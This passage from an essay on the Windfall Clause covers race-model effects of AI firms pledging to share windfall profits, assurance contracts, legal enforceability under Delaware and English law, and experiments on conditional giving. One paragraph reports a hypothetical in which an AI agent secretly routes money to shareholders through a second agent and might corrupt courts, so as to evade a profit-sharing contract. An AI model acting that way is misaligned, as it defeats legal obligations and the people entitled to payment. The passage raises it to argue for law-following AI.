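The effect also depends on which firm signs. In the two-firm example, if only the leader pledges half its prize, the follower has less to fear from losing, and the leader can raise its safety to 0.40, nearly as high as if both had signed. If only the follower pledges, safety rises to just 0.26, because the follower still gets nothing when the leader wins. This is a problem because, when firms sign for reputation, the clause appeals most to those least likely to succeed. Before a leader emerges, nobody knows whose pledge will matter most, so the safest course is to have every firm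 sign.

Bova and colleagues propose an assurance contract, under which the winner owes nothing unless every competitor has signed. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) explains such contracts with the example of a town that must build a dyke to stop a flood. A resident who works on it alone loses 100, and the town floods anyway. If everyone works, each gains 900, but a resident who stays at home while the others build gains 950. Each resident therefore does better by staying at home, whatever the others do, so the town floods.

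Now the mayor announces that work will start only if everybody agrees to help. Nobody can waste effort on a dyke that will never be finished or stay at home while the others build, so agreeing is in everyone's interest, provided everyone else agrees. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, studied a related scheme that refunds contributions if they fall short of the cost, and showed that voluntary giving can then pay for the good efficiently.

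Residents who expect others to refuse still have no reason to walk to the town hall, so the contract can fail simply because people expect it to. Tabarrok's solution is for an organiser to pay a bonus to everyone who signed if the contract fails. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) describes a donor who is asked for $80 towards something worth $100 to them. If enough others give, the donor gains $20, and if not, the donor collects the bonus, so giving is the better choice either way.

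A foundation could promise each signatory a few million dollars if any of the five leading AI developers refused to sign. That would persuade firms that hold back only because they expect others to. A firm with a safe lead would still refuse, because it loses by signing, and the foundation would have to pay the other four. Requiring unanimity also gives each firm a veto, and somebody has to decide which firms count as competitors. A start-up founded the following year, or a state-backed laboratory abroad, could win the race without having signed.

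Assurance contracts are one kind of conditional commitment. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved that in any two-player game, with a rich enough set of conditional commitments, the players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could secure alone. This holds even if they play only once and either may decline to commit.

In one example, two divorcing spouses can each be cooperative or aggressive. Left to themselves, both are aggressive. But each can hire a lawyer who is known to cooperate with lawyers of the same kind and to fight all others. Hiring such a lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do so, they settle.

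The wording of the condition matters because two pledges that each depend on what the other party does can be impossible to keep together. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, for example, no pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by making each commitment depend on the other party's commitment rather than on its eventual actions. An AI firm could likewise promise to share its prize if its rival has signed a document with the same text, which anyone can check on the day.

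The theorem shows which outcomes are possible, but it gives little help in predicting what firms will do. The possible outcomes include the bad ones the players started with, so the players would still have to talk and settle on a particular contract. Conditional promises can also benefit the firms and harm everyone else. Kalai and colleagues mention shops that promise to match any competitor's price, which can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller even though the promise sounds generous.

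The two-player theorem also assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs, but AI firms have private information about their own progress. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the result to players with private information, but only for outcomes that give nobody a reason to misrepresent what they know. A leader hiding a breakthrough may have such a reason.

### Who receives the money

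All the calculations so far assume that the winner and the loser value the donations equally. The forum writer Larks disputes this in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, arguing that the control over donations that might tempt managers to sign would also give them more reason to win. Larks calls the donations a "massive slush fund for political pet projects", which only the winner would get to spend.

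In the race model, suppose the pledge is still half the prize and the winner still values its own donations at 80 cents on the dollar, but the loser dislikes those donations as much as the winner's profits. The pledge then raises safety only from 0.25 to 0.26 and lowers the winner's payoff from 0.25 to 0.23. If control over the donations made winning twice as valuable to managers without making losers any better or worse off, the pledge would make the race more dangerous, with safety falling to 0.22.

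Larks suggests fixing the beneficiaries in advance. If every firm names the same ones, the winner gains no special influence and the loser can value the donations as much as the winner does, which restores the safety level of 0.45. Equal cash payments to everyone in the world would achieve this, but Larks thinks they could be hard to carry out. Larks also considers the United Nations and the US government, and finds no option ideal. When a commenter asked whether board oversight would be enough, Larks doubted it because many technology companies have weak boards and founders with extra votes. An independent distributor would address much of the objection, but only if the firms could not choose who ran it.

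The losing firms' shareholders might also benefit. Suppose five companies have equal chances and one will take the whole market. An investor in a single company has a 20% chance of a fortune and an 80% chance of nothing. If the five agreed that the winner would divide the prize equally, the investor would be sure of a fifth, which most people would prefer. The agreement hedges against a rival's win, so it gives shareholders a direct financial reason to sign, which the appeal to reputation does not.

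Many investors already have this hedge through index funds, which hold shares in several of the competitors. Larks points out that donating the winner's profits to charity would weaken it, because those profits would no longer reach the retirement accounts of people who had backed the losers. The hedge is worth most to founders and employees whose wealth is tied up in one company, and it would give nothing to the public. Larks also thinks that naming the investors in all the AI firms as beneficiaries would probably break antitrust law.

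Paying the losers would nonetheless slow a race more cheaply than giving to charity, as a newer model helps to show. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two rivals deciding when to deploy a powerful AI. The first to deploy takes most of the prize, but both suffer if the system causes a catastrophe. A catastrophe would cost a player the same whether it deployed first or second, so the size of that cost doesn't affect the decision to go first. Suppose that deployment costs 1, a catastrophe costs each side 10, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. If the winner takes the whole prize, a player will deploy as soon as the prize is worth 1.25. But deployment has a negative expected value for that player until the prize reaches 3.75, and for the two together until it reaches 6.25. Tan calls the range from 1.25 to 3.75 the "suicide region".

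Tan proposes a windfall clause as one solution and calculates what share of the prize must go to the second player to delay deployment until it benefits both. With these numbers the share is 40%, and it approaches 50% as the catastrophe gets worse. But the Windfall Clause designed by O'Keefe and colleagues does not pay the second player. Each dollar the winner gives the second player narrows the gap between them by two dollars, while a dollar given to a cause they value equally narrows it by one. A charitable clause would therefore have to take 80% of the prize to have the same effect.

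Tan's result is bleaker than that of Armstrong and colleagues because Tan assumes the system is equally risky whoever deploys it, so a player gains no safety by holding back. In the older model, a follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety, and fear of the shared disaster partly deters it.

### When the assumptions fail

In the race model, a disaster hurts every firm equally, but some disasters, such as a failed product or a ruinous lawsuit, would hurt mainly the firm responsible. If the leader's failure destroyed only the leader's prize and left the follower with a payoff of 0.2, the same as if the leader had succeeded, safety in the worked example would be 0.40 without a pledge and 0.63 if both firms pledged half. The pledge still raises safety, although the firms start out more careful because a follower that stays behind avoids the risk.

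The model also has firms choose their level of safety only once, whereas real developers watch each other for years. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a race over many rounds, choosing between safe and unsafe development. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead, and unsafe choices remained common even when the maximum risk of losing everything was 90%. This suggests that a pledge that softens defeat might help by influencing those who are behind. The experiment can't show that such a pledge would work, because players couldn't promise to share the prize.

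Repeated interaction may also help firms restrain themselves without a pledge. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment and that both lose everything in a disaster. When neither firm is ahead, both pause unless their systems have gone too far beyond what safety research can handle, in which case they race.

The most important assumption is that the winner will pay. Firms choose their safety before anyone has won, so the race becomes safer because they believe the winner will share. If they all think there is only a 50% chance that the winner will pay, a pledge of half the prize has the same effect as a pledge of a quarter, and safety in the example falls from 0.45 to 0.32. Once the winner has a safe system, it has nothing more to gain from sharing, and it could keep a prize worth 1 instead of 0.9 by breaking the pledge. The model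 leaves out whether a court could make it pay.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) allowed for cheats. They simulated a population of developers that copy whichever strategies are most successful. Before a race, two developers can agree to work safely, and the agreement stands only if both consent. If one signs and then cuts corners, the other party or an outside institution slows it down as punishment. Developers that never signed are free to take risks. With these penalties, voluntary agreements increased safe behaviour where society needed it without discouraging risks that were worth taking. The result is encouraging for conditional pledges, but it relies on punishing cheats during the race, while they still have something to lose, whereas a windfall pledge falls due after the race.

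The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, roughly estimates how much the commercial prize for leading adds to the danger. In the model, three labs decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, between the arrival of AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline, which borrows a scenario from forecasters at the AI Futures Project, each lab spends half its computing power on this research and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The commercial prize makes up half of what the labs stand to gain.

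Gan finds that if the prize made up a quarter instead, the labs would cut this research to about 8% of their computing power, and the risk would fall to 49%. A pledge would achieve this only if the winner gave away two-thirds of the prize to causes the labs didn't value. If speed had no effect on who won the prize, the risk would fall to 12%. A common rule that set every lab's research for their joint benefit would reduce it to 6%. So sharing the prize could remove much of the danger in this model, though again only at rates far above those in the Windfall Clause. The figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. If the baseline risk is 25%, competition for the prize explains less of the danger, and sharing the prize would achieve less.

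In Gan's model, promising to slow down works less well than shrinking the prize. If one lab cut its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the industry would get 27% of the safety that the rule would bring. If all three promised to slow down, each would gain by speeding up again. A pledge to share the prize avoids this problem because it changes what the labs want to do. Nobody has to check how fast they are working, as long as the labs believe that the winner will pay.

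## Whether a winner could be held to the promise

The less rivals trust the winner to pay, the more the winner must promise to have the same effect on the race. In the example based on Tan's model, the second player needs 40% of the prize, so the winner would have to promise 80% if rivals thought there was a 50% chance of payment.

### Why success changes the promisor's interest

Economists first worked out this problem for governments. Kydland and Prescott used patents as an example in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Before an invention exists, a government does well to promise inventors a temporary monopoly, because otherwise few people would spend money on inventing. Once the invention exists, the government would do better to let everyone copy it. Inventors can anticipate this, so a government that always does what is best at the time will get fewer inventions.

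At every date, the government in the example weighs all the future effects of its decision. But it can no longer influence what people did earlier, when they acted on what they expected it to decide. Kydland and Prescott show that the best plan made in advance differs from the best decision made on the day whenever expectations about the later policy affect what people do earlier and those earlier actions matter.

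A windfall pledge is meant to change how staff, rivals and governments behave before any firm has won. Once a firm has won, if it serves only its shareholders and nobody can punish it for breaking the pledge, it does best by paying nothing.

Governments honour patents partly because they want more inventions. A winning AI firm would also have some reason to protect its reputation, since it would still employ people, deal with governments and owe a new payment every year. But it would already have hired the staff and beaten the rivals that the promise was meant to influence.

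Raymond Vernon, a scholar of multinational companies, described a related reversal in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) and called it the "obsolescing bargain". *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains how it works. A mining company can choose between several countries and knows how to extract the ore, so a government that wants a mine has to offer generous terms. But the company can't move the mine once it's built. The government can then raise taxes or seize the mine, and is especially likely to do so if the mine is far more profitable than either side expected.

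Vernon's model became a popular explanation for the nationalisations of the early 1970s, but Eden and colleagues report that later studies found few bargains that broke down this way. Companies could often protect themselves. When Chile nationalised two American copper companies in 1971, Kennecott had built up allies in Chile and abroad and won nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had no allies in Chile and got nothing. Manufacturers usually held on to their terms as long as the host country wanted their next technology. In Mexico, the government had the most power over foreign car makers before it let them in, and they gained power once local suppliers and dealers depended on them.

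An AI firm that earned 2% of world output would probably resemble the car makers, because so many other businesses would depend on it, but unlike them it would be the one that had made the promise. The studies suggest that a promise survives if the weaker side has allies or controls something the stronger side still needs. A charity that exists only to receive the windfall has neither. Governments have more to bargain with, such as permits for data centres, but they might prefer to use that leverage to get taxes for themselves.

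### The legal case for the Windfall Clause

O'Keefe and colleagues base their legal argument mainly on the law of Delaware, where a large share of major American companies are incorporated. Delaware courts generally defer to directors who make an honest business decision, including a decision to give money away. They also expect a gift to be reasonable in size, and they use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, 10% of taxable income, as a guide.

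O'Keefe and colleagues cite only one Delaware case on the size of gifts, *Sullivan v. Hammer*, which concerned a donation to a museum. The parties' estimates of the donation ranged from 7% to 17% of the company's net income, and the court approved a settlement that included it. The imaginary firm in the earlier example would owe 9.8% of its profit, just inside the guideline, but a firm in the top bracket could owe more than 40%. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should look instead at the expected cost at signing. The clause would be a modest gift by that measure, provided that the firm signed while a windfall still looked unlikely.

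A shareholder who waits to sue until the payments begin should be too late, because Delaware courts usually allow three years from the original decision. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, a company had agreed in 1986 to charter seven ships for ten years, allegedly to benefit the people who controlled it. A shareholder sued in 1990 and argued that each payment was a new wrong. The court disagreed, because the payments were owed under a contract still in force.

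Courts are also reluctant to cancel an innocent party's rights. When shareholders of the energy company El Paso challenged its sale to Kinder Morgan, the judge thought they would probably prove wrongdoing on El Paso's side, but refused to rewrite the deal because Kinder Morgan had never agreed to the new terms. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a court to protect the distributor, the body that would receive the windfall, in the same way.

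The distributor also needs the firm's promise to be legally binding. American courts seldom enforce a promise to make a gift, because the recipient gives nothing in return, but they make an exception for charity. O'Keefe and colleagues cite an example from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. A donor promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two. The donor's estate owes the rest, because the university had continued its fundraising campaign in the meantime. California and New York require evidence that someone acted on the promise. A distributor could meet that requirement by setting itself up to receive the money.

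This analysis is untested. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a court may be more willing than usual to depart from precedent with such a novel contract. The three-year limit also has an exception for "unusual circumstances", and a charitable payment of $488 billion a year might well qualify.

A more serious limitation is that the strongest parts of the argument deal with a shareholder who tries to stop a willing firm from paying, and are less helpful if the firm itself refuses. The distributor would then have to sue one of the richest companies in history and persuade a court to order a remedy that made up for the loss.

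### Ten million dollars against ten trillion

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that a firm that succeeded would almost certainly look for a way out of its pledge. If it made $11 trillion in a year and could keep $10 trillion of that by escaping the clause, it would be rational to spend nearly $10 trillion on lawyers for that year alone. The people drafting the clause have to anticipate this decades earlier, with a small budget because the windfall still seems unlikely. Even if they had $10 million, which Leike considered wildly generous, the firm could spend a million times as much on challenging the clause.

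Leike doubted that any court case had ever been as lopsided as a million to one. In the $206 billion American tobacco settlement, the states' lawyers earned more than $8 billion, so the cigarette companies would have had to spend only about $8,000 on their defence to reach that ratio. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's spent several million dollars suing two activists, a part-time bar worker and an unemployed postal worker, who defended themselves for ten years on about £30,000. That ratio was below a thousand to one. The activists lost, although the judge upheld some of their criticisms of the company, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the lack of legal aid had made the trial unfair.

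Leike's figures, which were only illustrative, overstate what a firm would owe under the schedule proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues. A bill of $10 trillion on profits of $11 trillion fits Bostrom's original idea, in which the firm gives away everything above $1 trillion. Under the proposed schedule, a firm with that profit in 2060 would owe about $1.7 trillion, or 170,000 times the drafting budget. In O'Keefe and colleagues' own worked example, the ratio is about 49,000 to one. Both ratios are still far higher than any in Leike's cases.

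The comparison is also weak because Leike compares the cost of drafting a contract with the amount in dispute, while the figures from the court cases show what each side spent on litigation. A distributor with a good claim to $488 billion could probably find lawyers who would work for a share of it, and in the tobacco case the states paid their lawyers through incentive fees. So the distributor would not necessarily be badly outspent at trial. But better lawyers may not be able to make up for a real gap in the contract's wording.

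One reply to Leike is that legal spending has diminishing returns. After a firm has hired the best lawyers and examined all the evidence, another billion dollars is unlikely to change the outcome, which depends on the facts and the judge. This is a good reply about litigation, but the firm could also spend money on lobbying for a law that cancels the contract, or on reorganising itself so that the contract no longer applies. O'Keefe and colleagues also mention bribes and threats to judges, witnesses and lawmakers. It is much less clear that returns diminish quickly for these other uses of money. Governments and other wealthy parties might spend money to support the distributor, but only if they expected to benefit.

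The firm would also have better AI than anyone else. Leike's critique partly inspired Cullen O'Keefe's thinking about the consequences, which he discusses in *Law-Following AI 3*. In his example, two firms agree to split their profits, and one of them has an AI agent whose goal is to make that firm's shareholders richer. The agent could create a second agent that earns money outside the company and sends cheques directly to the shareholders. The money would never appear in the company's accounts, so the other firm would struggle to detect it or recover its share. The first agent might also corrupt the courts.

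O'Keefe proposes that the firms agree in advance to use only agents that obey the law, and let a neutral inspector check them. In a dispute, neither side could use AI unless the other had free and equal access to it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) developed the underlying idea into a general case for designing AI agents to obey human laws. Equal access to AI lawyers would help the distributor, but it is one more promise that the distributor would have to enforce against the same firm. The secret cheques seem most plausible for a company with a few owners who trust each other, since a company with millions of shareholders could hardly keep them secret.

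### What an English court could order

In *England & Wales & Windfalls* and a companion essay, John Bridge, then a law student, examined how the clause would fare under English law. Bridge thought the main problem was what a court would do if the firm broke its promise, and wasn't worried about whether directors could lawfully sign.

If the firm has made the profits and doesn't pay, the distributor's case is fairly strong, because the sum owed is easy to calculate. Bridge was more concerned about an earlier breach, such as a sale of the technology just before it becomes enormously profitable. The court would then have to estimate the distributor's loss. English judges multiply the loss by the chance that it would have occurred, but they award nothing if that chance is no more than "remote speculation".

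Suppose windfall payments would start in five years and, if they were certain, would have a present value of $3.3 trillion, as in the earlier calculation. If the firm has a 5% chance of success, the distributor has lost something worth about $167 billion. But a judge who finds it absurd that one company could soon earn more than 1% of world output would award nothing. The evidence most likely to change the judge's mind would be in the firm's files.

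Supporters' argument that directors may sign the clause depends on a windfall being very unlikely. A firm that later broke the promise could argue, for the same reason, that the distributor had lost nothing. Supporters can consistently hold that directors may sign and that the distributor's loss is real, because a windfall can be improbable when a firm signs and probable ten years later. But the firm's lawyers would quote what everyone had written when it signed.

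The distributor could instead ask for specific performance, a court order to carry out the promise. English courts usually grant this only if money would be inadequate compensation, and they may well decide that money is adequate when the promise was to pay money. They won't grant it to someone who gave nothing in return for the promise. They also won't force a firm to break a contract with another party that acted in good faith, which makes a sale of the technology particularly hard to reverse.

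Bridge gives the example of a large shareholder who privately believes that one division of the firm has an 80% chance of triggering the clause soon. The shareholder pushes the firm to sell the division to a company that hasn't signed. The buyer pays in its own shares, which the firm passes on to its shareholders, so they will still profit from the technology even though the clause no longer covers it. To undo the sale, the distributor would have to prove what the division was worth, that this was enough to trigger the clause, that the firm broke the contract deliberately or negligently, and that the buyer acted in bad faith. A court would see through a sham company created for the purpose, but a genuine buyer might know no more about the division's value than the judge.

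O'Keefe and colleagues thought that selling to a firm not bound by the clause would rarely make sense. The price would count as profit, so the seller would owe part of it under the clause, and its shareholders would gain only if the buyer paid more than the technology was worth to the seller. This argument works for a cash sale at full value, but less well if the firm sells early, before others recognise what the division could earn. In the 2060 example, a firm owes nothing on its first $268 billion of profit. If it had no other profits and sold the division for $200 billion in the buyer's shares, it would owe nothing, and its shareholders would own part of the buyer when the windfall came.

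O'Keefe and colleagues also rely on the duty of good faith that American law implies in every contract. English courts rarely imply such a duty, and Bridge found that they have tended to interpret it narrowly even when the parties write it into the contract. Bridge therefore recommends specific prohibitions as well. For example, the contract could bar the firm from exchanging any technology for shares without giving the distributor a day's notice, so that the distributor could ask a court to stop the exchange.

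Competition law is a smaller risk, but it affects how firms would sign. If many AI companies publicly adopted the clause, the British competition authority might treat this as coordination between rivals, which would make the agreements void. Bridge considers that a stretch, but notes that a firm with windfall profits would have a reason to argue for it. Bridge therefore advises signatories to avoid heavy publicity and not to encourage others to join. A firm that followed this advice would lose much of the goodwill that gave it a reason to sign. The advice is even harder to reconcile with an assurance contract, in which rivals openly agree to sign together.

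Bridge had asked for an experienced barrister to check the conclusions and shelved the project in 2023, so the conclusions are better read as a list of risks than as settled law. The parties could choose the law of another country, but the rules on damages are similar across the common-law world, and the firm would have to agree to any law less favourable to it.

### When breaking the promise pays

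Lawyers and economists use the term efficient breach for breaking a contract because paying for the breach costs less than keeping the promise. Let *D* be the sum the firm owes, *q* its chance of escaping payment, and *L* everything else that a breach would cost it, including lawyers and lost goodwill. Keeping the promise costs *D*. Breaking it costs *L*, plus *D* if the firm loses, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. Breaking the promise is cheaper when

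*L* + (1 − *q*) × *D* < *D*, or *L* < *q* × *D*

A firm that owes $488 billion for one year could have good financial reason to refuse to pay, even with little chance of winning the dispute. If the dispute costs it $8 billion, about what the states' lawyers earned in the tobacco case, refusing makes financial sense whenever its chance of winning is above 1.6%. If the scandal costs it another $40 billion in lost business, that threshold rises to only about 10%. Executives who believe in the cause might pay regardless, but shareholders with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake could replace them.

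A firm that earns 10% a year on its money would also gain about $44 billion by paying a year late, even if it was sure to lose in the end. The clause should therefore charge interest at a rate close to what the firm can earn.

A penalty would deter more directly. If a firm has a 20% chance of escape and other costs are negligible, it will break the promise unless losing would cost it at least 1.25 times the original debt, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The required penalty rises with the chance of escape, and at 50% the firm would have to owe double. English courts strike out penalties that are out of all proportion to the claimant's legitimate interest, which limits how large a penalty the drafters could set.

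The chance of escape also affects which firms sign. In the earlier example, a firm that gained $5 billion from signing would sign if it put its chance of a windfall below 4.6%. If it sees a 50% chance of escaping payment after a windfall, its expected payment halves and the limit rises to 9.3%. Closing loopholes will therefore strengthen the promise but put off some of the likely winners it is meant to bind.

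### Which safeguards address which failure

The small payments that O'Keefe and colleagues want firms to make before a windfall would show that a firm meant to be bound. If a firm missed one, the dispute would also start while the firm was still small enough for a court to control. But these payments hardly change the incentive to break the promise later. In the worked example, the firm could keep paying the $24 billion it owes at the 1% rate and dispute the other $464 billion.

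Profit-shifting is easier to prevent, because the clause can bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. Consolidated accounts already include every subsidiary in which the parent owns a majority. American companies used to avoid tax by leaving profits abroad, because the tax fell due only when the money came home, but a private contract doesn't need to copy that rule. Paying the windfall out as dividends before settling with the distributor should also fail, since a company may pay dividends only from what is left after its debts. None of this covers an unrelated buyer, and a parent that kept only a 49% stake in its most valuable business might also escape unless the clause covered minority stakes.

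To avoid relying on a sceptical judge, Bridge proposes that a panel of experts set the damages. English courts rarely overturn such decisions, and specialists in AI and economics should be better than a judge at assessing whether a windfall was a real prospect. The firm, however, would have a say in choosing the panel and would favour people who doubted that AI would advance quickly. Experts also disagree so widely about the pace of AI that the award could depend mostly on who sat on the panel, and the firm would know more about its own progress than any of the panellists. Bridge also suggests that the contract could state that a windfall is not remote speculation, but thinks a court would probably strike this out as a penalty.

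Independent recipients address a different problem, that nobody may have both the right to sue and enough reason to. If the clause benefited everyone in the world, each person would have little to gain from a lawsuit and would struggle to organise one with others. A single distributor that stands to receive the whole payment has a strong reason to sue for it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring the firm to pay the distributor's legal fees, since the distributor might have almost no money before the windfall. A fund that the firm owns, as Anthropic owns its charitable fund, can't serve as an independent enforcer.

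An independent distributor might still settle for too little. If it accepted half of what the firm owed in the example, it would receive $244 billion, which is far more than any charity has ever had to spend and might seem better than years in court. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow a possible remedy from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne. In the United States, usually only a state's attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money. Manne proposes that a charity's founding documents give an outside "contract plaintiff" the right to monitor the managers and sue them. Such a plaintiff could also challenge a settlement that was too generous to the firm.

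Equity is the most promising remedy for the sale of the technology. If the distributor already owns shares in the firm, any deal that gives the buyer's shares to the firm's owners must include the distributor. Bridge adds that an English court is more likely to order a firm to hand over shares than cash, if the shares belong to a special class that nobody can buy on the market. But a firm that only promises to issue shares after a windfall can still sell the technology first. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest bonds that turn into shares when the firm reaches windfall profits. The distributor could hold these from the start, although their terms would also have to cover a sale before they converted.

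Bonds of this kind would keep the pledge conditional, so they need not cost the firm more than a cash promise it fully intended to keep. But O'Keefe and colleagues also want firms to be able to raise money after signing, so they would let a signatory issue new preferred shares with a stronger claim on the windfall than the distributor's. A firm that wanted to escape its pledge could sell such shares cheaply to its existing owners and leave the distributor with very little. The firm's directors would owe duties to the distributor as a shareholder, and a court might block the sale on that ground. But the distributor could not vote against the sale, because O'Keefe and colleagues recommend nonvoting shares to avoid the problems that come with large stakes in companies.

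Shares also depend on courts that can enforce company law against the firm that issued them, even if it has become very powerful. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend choosing a country with reliable courts and wide jurisdiction, but they concede that a firm with windfall profits might be strong enough to undermine enforcement. A government could probably still compel such a firm to pay, but it would have to choose between enforcing a gift to the whole world and taxing the money for its own citizens.

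## Experiments on promising before the outcome is known

People tend to promise more of a prize before they know whether they have won it than they give away after winning. *Ex-ante Commitments to "Give if you Win" Exceed Donations After a Win* (Kellner, Reinstein and Riener, 2018) reports this result from five experiments with 1,363 participants. These experiments are the closest parallel to a windfall pledge. If courts can't reliably make a winning firm pay, the pledge depends heavily on how the firm's leaders feel about it before and after the win.

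Each participant completed a survey or task and had a chance of winning a small prize. Kellner and colleagues asked some participants, chosen at random, to commit beforehand to donating to charity if they won, and asked others for a donation only after they had won.

| Setting | Prize | Chance of winning | Gave after winning | Committed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, none of them students | £10 | 50% or 10% | 40% | 60% |
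| University survey | £10 voucher | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| University careers promotion | £20 voucher | 25% | 31% | 31% |
| Laboratory | €7 on top of €7 pay | 50% | 64% | 74% |
| Valentine's card website | Restaurant voucher, £20–30 | Not stated | 13% | 35% |

Across all five experiments, 43% of people gave something when asked after a win, and the average gift was 13.8% of the winnings. Asking beforehand raised these figures to about 53% and 17.3%. The increase in the average gift is modest and uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 6 percentage points. One of the clearest effects was among the online workers, who committed £1.87 on average when asked beforehand and gave £0.97 when asked after a win. There was hardly any difference at the careers promotion.

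### Why the timing matters

People who had yet to learn the result promised more than winners gave. Standard economic theory predicts no difference, since someone who would give £2 of a £10 prize after winning should also promise £2 beforehand if the promise takes effect only if they win. The odds of winning shouldn't matter either, because they reduce the donor's expected cost and the charity's expected benefit in the same proportion. A theory based on mood predicts that winners would give more, since the pleasure of winning ought to make people generous, and winners did report being much happier than losers.

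One explanation that does fit is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. A person with a 50% chance of £10 may think of themselves as having £5. If they promise £2 and then win, they keep £8, which is more than they expected. If they are asked only after winning, they already think of themselves as having £10, so keeping £8 feels like a loss.

The other explanation is signalling, where people make a promise to show generosity, to others or to themselves, even if nobody ever collects the money. A promise that may never be collected costs little on average, so it has to be larger to be convincing. People should therefore promise more when they are less likely to win. Kellner and colleagues tested this by giving some of the online workers a 10% chance of winning instead of 50%. Those workers promised £0.36 less on average. With only 80 people in each group,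 the true difference could be anything from £1.09 less to £0.37 more, so the result counts against signalling but doesn't rule it out.

The result is also relevant to the idea that firms will sign conditional pledges because success is unlikely. Cutting the chance of receiving the money from 50% to 10% reduced the expected cost of a promise to a fifth, yet people did not promise more. Perhaps people are willing to promise money because they don't have it yet, rather than because they probably never will.

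If loss aversion explains why people promise more before they know the outcome, they may become less willing to pledge well before the money arrives. Someone with a 90% chance of winning £10 would already think of themselves as having £9, so promising £2 would feel like a loss even before the draw. Investors in a leading AI firm could be in this position long before any windfall, because the share price they paid already reflects the expected gain. Kellner and colleagues tested no odds above 50%, so their results don't cover this case.

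Asking early mainly moved people from giving nothing to giving a moderate amount. It did not increase the number of the largest gifts, and it had less effect on people who were likely to be generous anyway. An early request might therefore persuade some reluctant firms to pledge, but these experiments give little reason to expect pledges as large as the 79% that made the example race fully safe.

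### What people promised and what they paid

In four of the five experiments, Kellner and colleagues deducted the donation automatically, so winners who had committed to give normally did. The online workers were unexpectedly allowed to change their minds after winning. Of the 30 winners who had promised something, none reduced the amount and four increased it. Two of the 19 who had promised nothing chose to give. But the workers made this second decision within minutes of the first. On the Valentine's website, winners had to take a further step to pay, and only 12 of the 20 who had pledged did so.

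A longer delay does not necessarily undermine a promise. In *Give More Tomorrow*, Breman (2006) worked with Diakonia, a Swedish charity with monthly donors. Callers asked 553 donors to increase their monthly gift from the next payment, and another 581 to increase it starting two months later. The average increase was 32% higher in the second group. Among donors who agreed to any increase, it was 19% higher, so the share who agreed must have been about 11% higher.

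A year later, 96.6% of the donors were still giving every month, and cancellations were about equally rare in the two groups. *Give more tomorrow* (Breman, 2011) reported a lasting effect in two field experiments. These pledges were not conditional, since donors owed the higher payments whatever happened to their income. But they show that people will commit more when the payments start later, and can keep paying once they start.

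*Time-Inconsistent Charitable Giving* (Andreoni and Serra-Garcia, 2016) found a similar effect of delay at the University of California, San Diego. The researchers asked participants to give $5 to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households. The share who agreed was 31% when the money would be deducted from their pay immediately and 45% when it would be deducted a week later. Those who agreed to the later deduction could not change their minds.

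The results were very different when people could withdraw. In *The Pledging Puzzle* (Andreoni and Serra-Garcia, 2021), participants could say they would like to donate the following week and make their final decision then. Almost two-thirds promised, but nearly half of them refused when the time came. The table combines the results of the two papers.

| What participants could do | Agreed in the first week | Had paid by the second week |
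|---|---|---|
| Give $5 at once | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Decide at once to pay in a week, with no second decision | 45% | 45% |
| Promise to give in a week, with a second decision | 65.5% | 34.8% |
| Give at once or promise | 69.5% | 35.4% |
| Give at once or promise, with a thank-you email after a promise | 69.5% | About 46% |

Allowing people to withdraw doubled the number who agreed, but the share who paid rose by only about four percentage points, which could easily be chance. The binding arrangement raised more money even though fewer people agreed to it, so someone who counted only promises would have picked the wrong arrangement. Counting the firms that have signed a pledge could mislead in the same way.

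The promises were least reliable when people could have given immediately. In that version, 71% of those who promised later refused, because the most willing donors had already given. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia argue that many of the rest promised to avoid the discomfort of saying no. A same-day email thanking them for the promise cut refusals to 48%, and recipients reported feeling more pressure to give. The email had little effect when promising was the only way to agree. A firm can't hand over a windfall it hasn't earned, so a promise of one needn't be an evasion. But outsiders have some reason for suspicion if a firm could also give something today and offers only a promise.

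Whether people keep a promise also seems to depend heavily on whether they have to act to keep it or to break it. Many of the Valentine's winners never took the step needed to pay, while hardly any of Diakonia's donors telephoned the charity or their bank to stop paying. Inertia is only part of the explanation, because Diakonia's donors were also unusually loyal, with the average monthly donor staying for seven years. Having to make a telephone call would not deter a firm that owed hundreds of billions of dollars from breaking its promise. The nearest equivalent for a firm is to give the distributor convertible bonds at the start, so that the firm would have to take them back to break its promise.

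### Promises that depend on other people's

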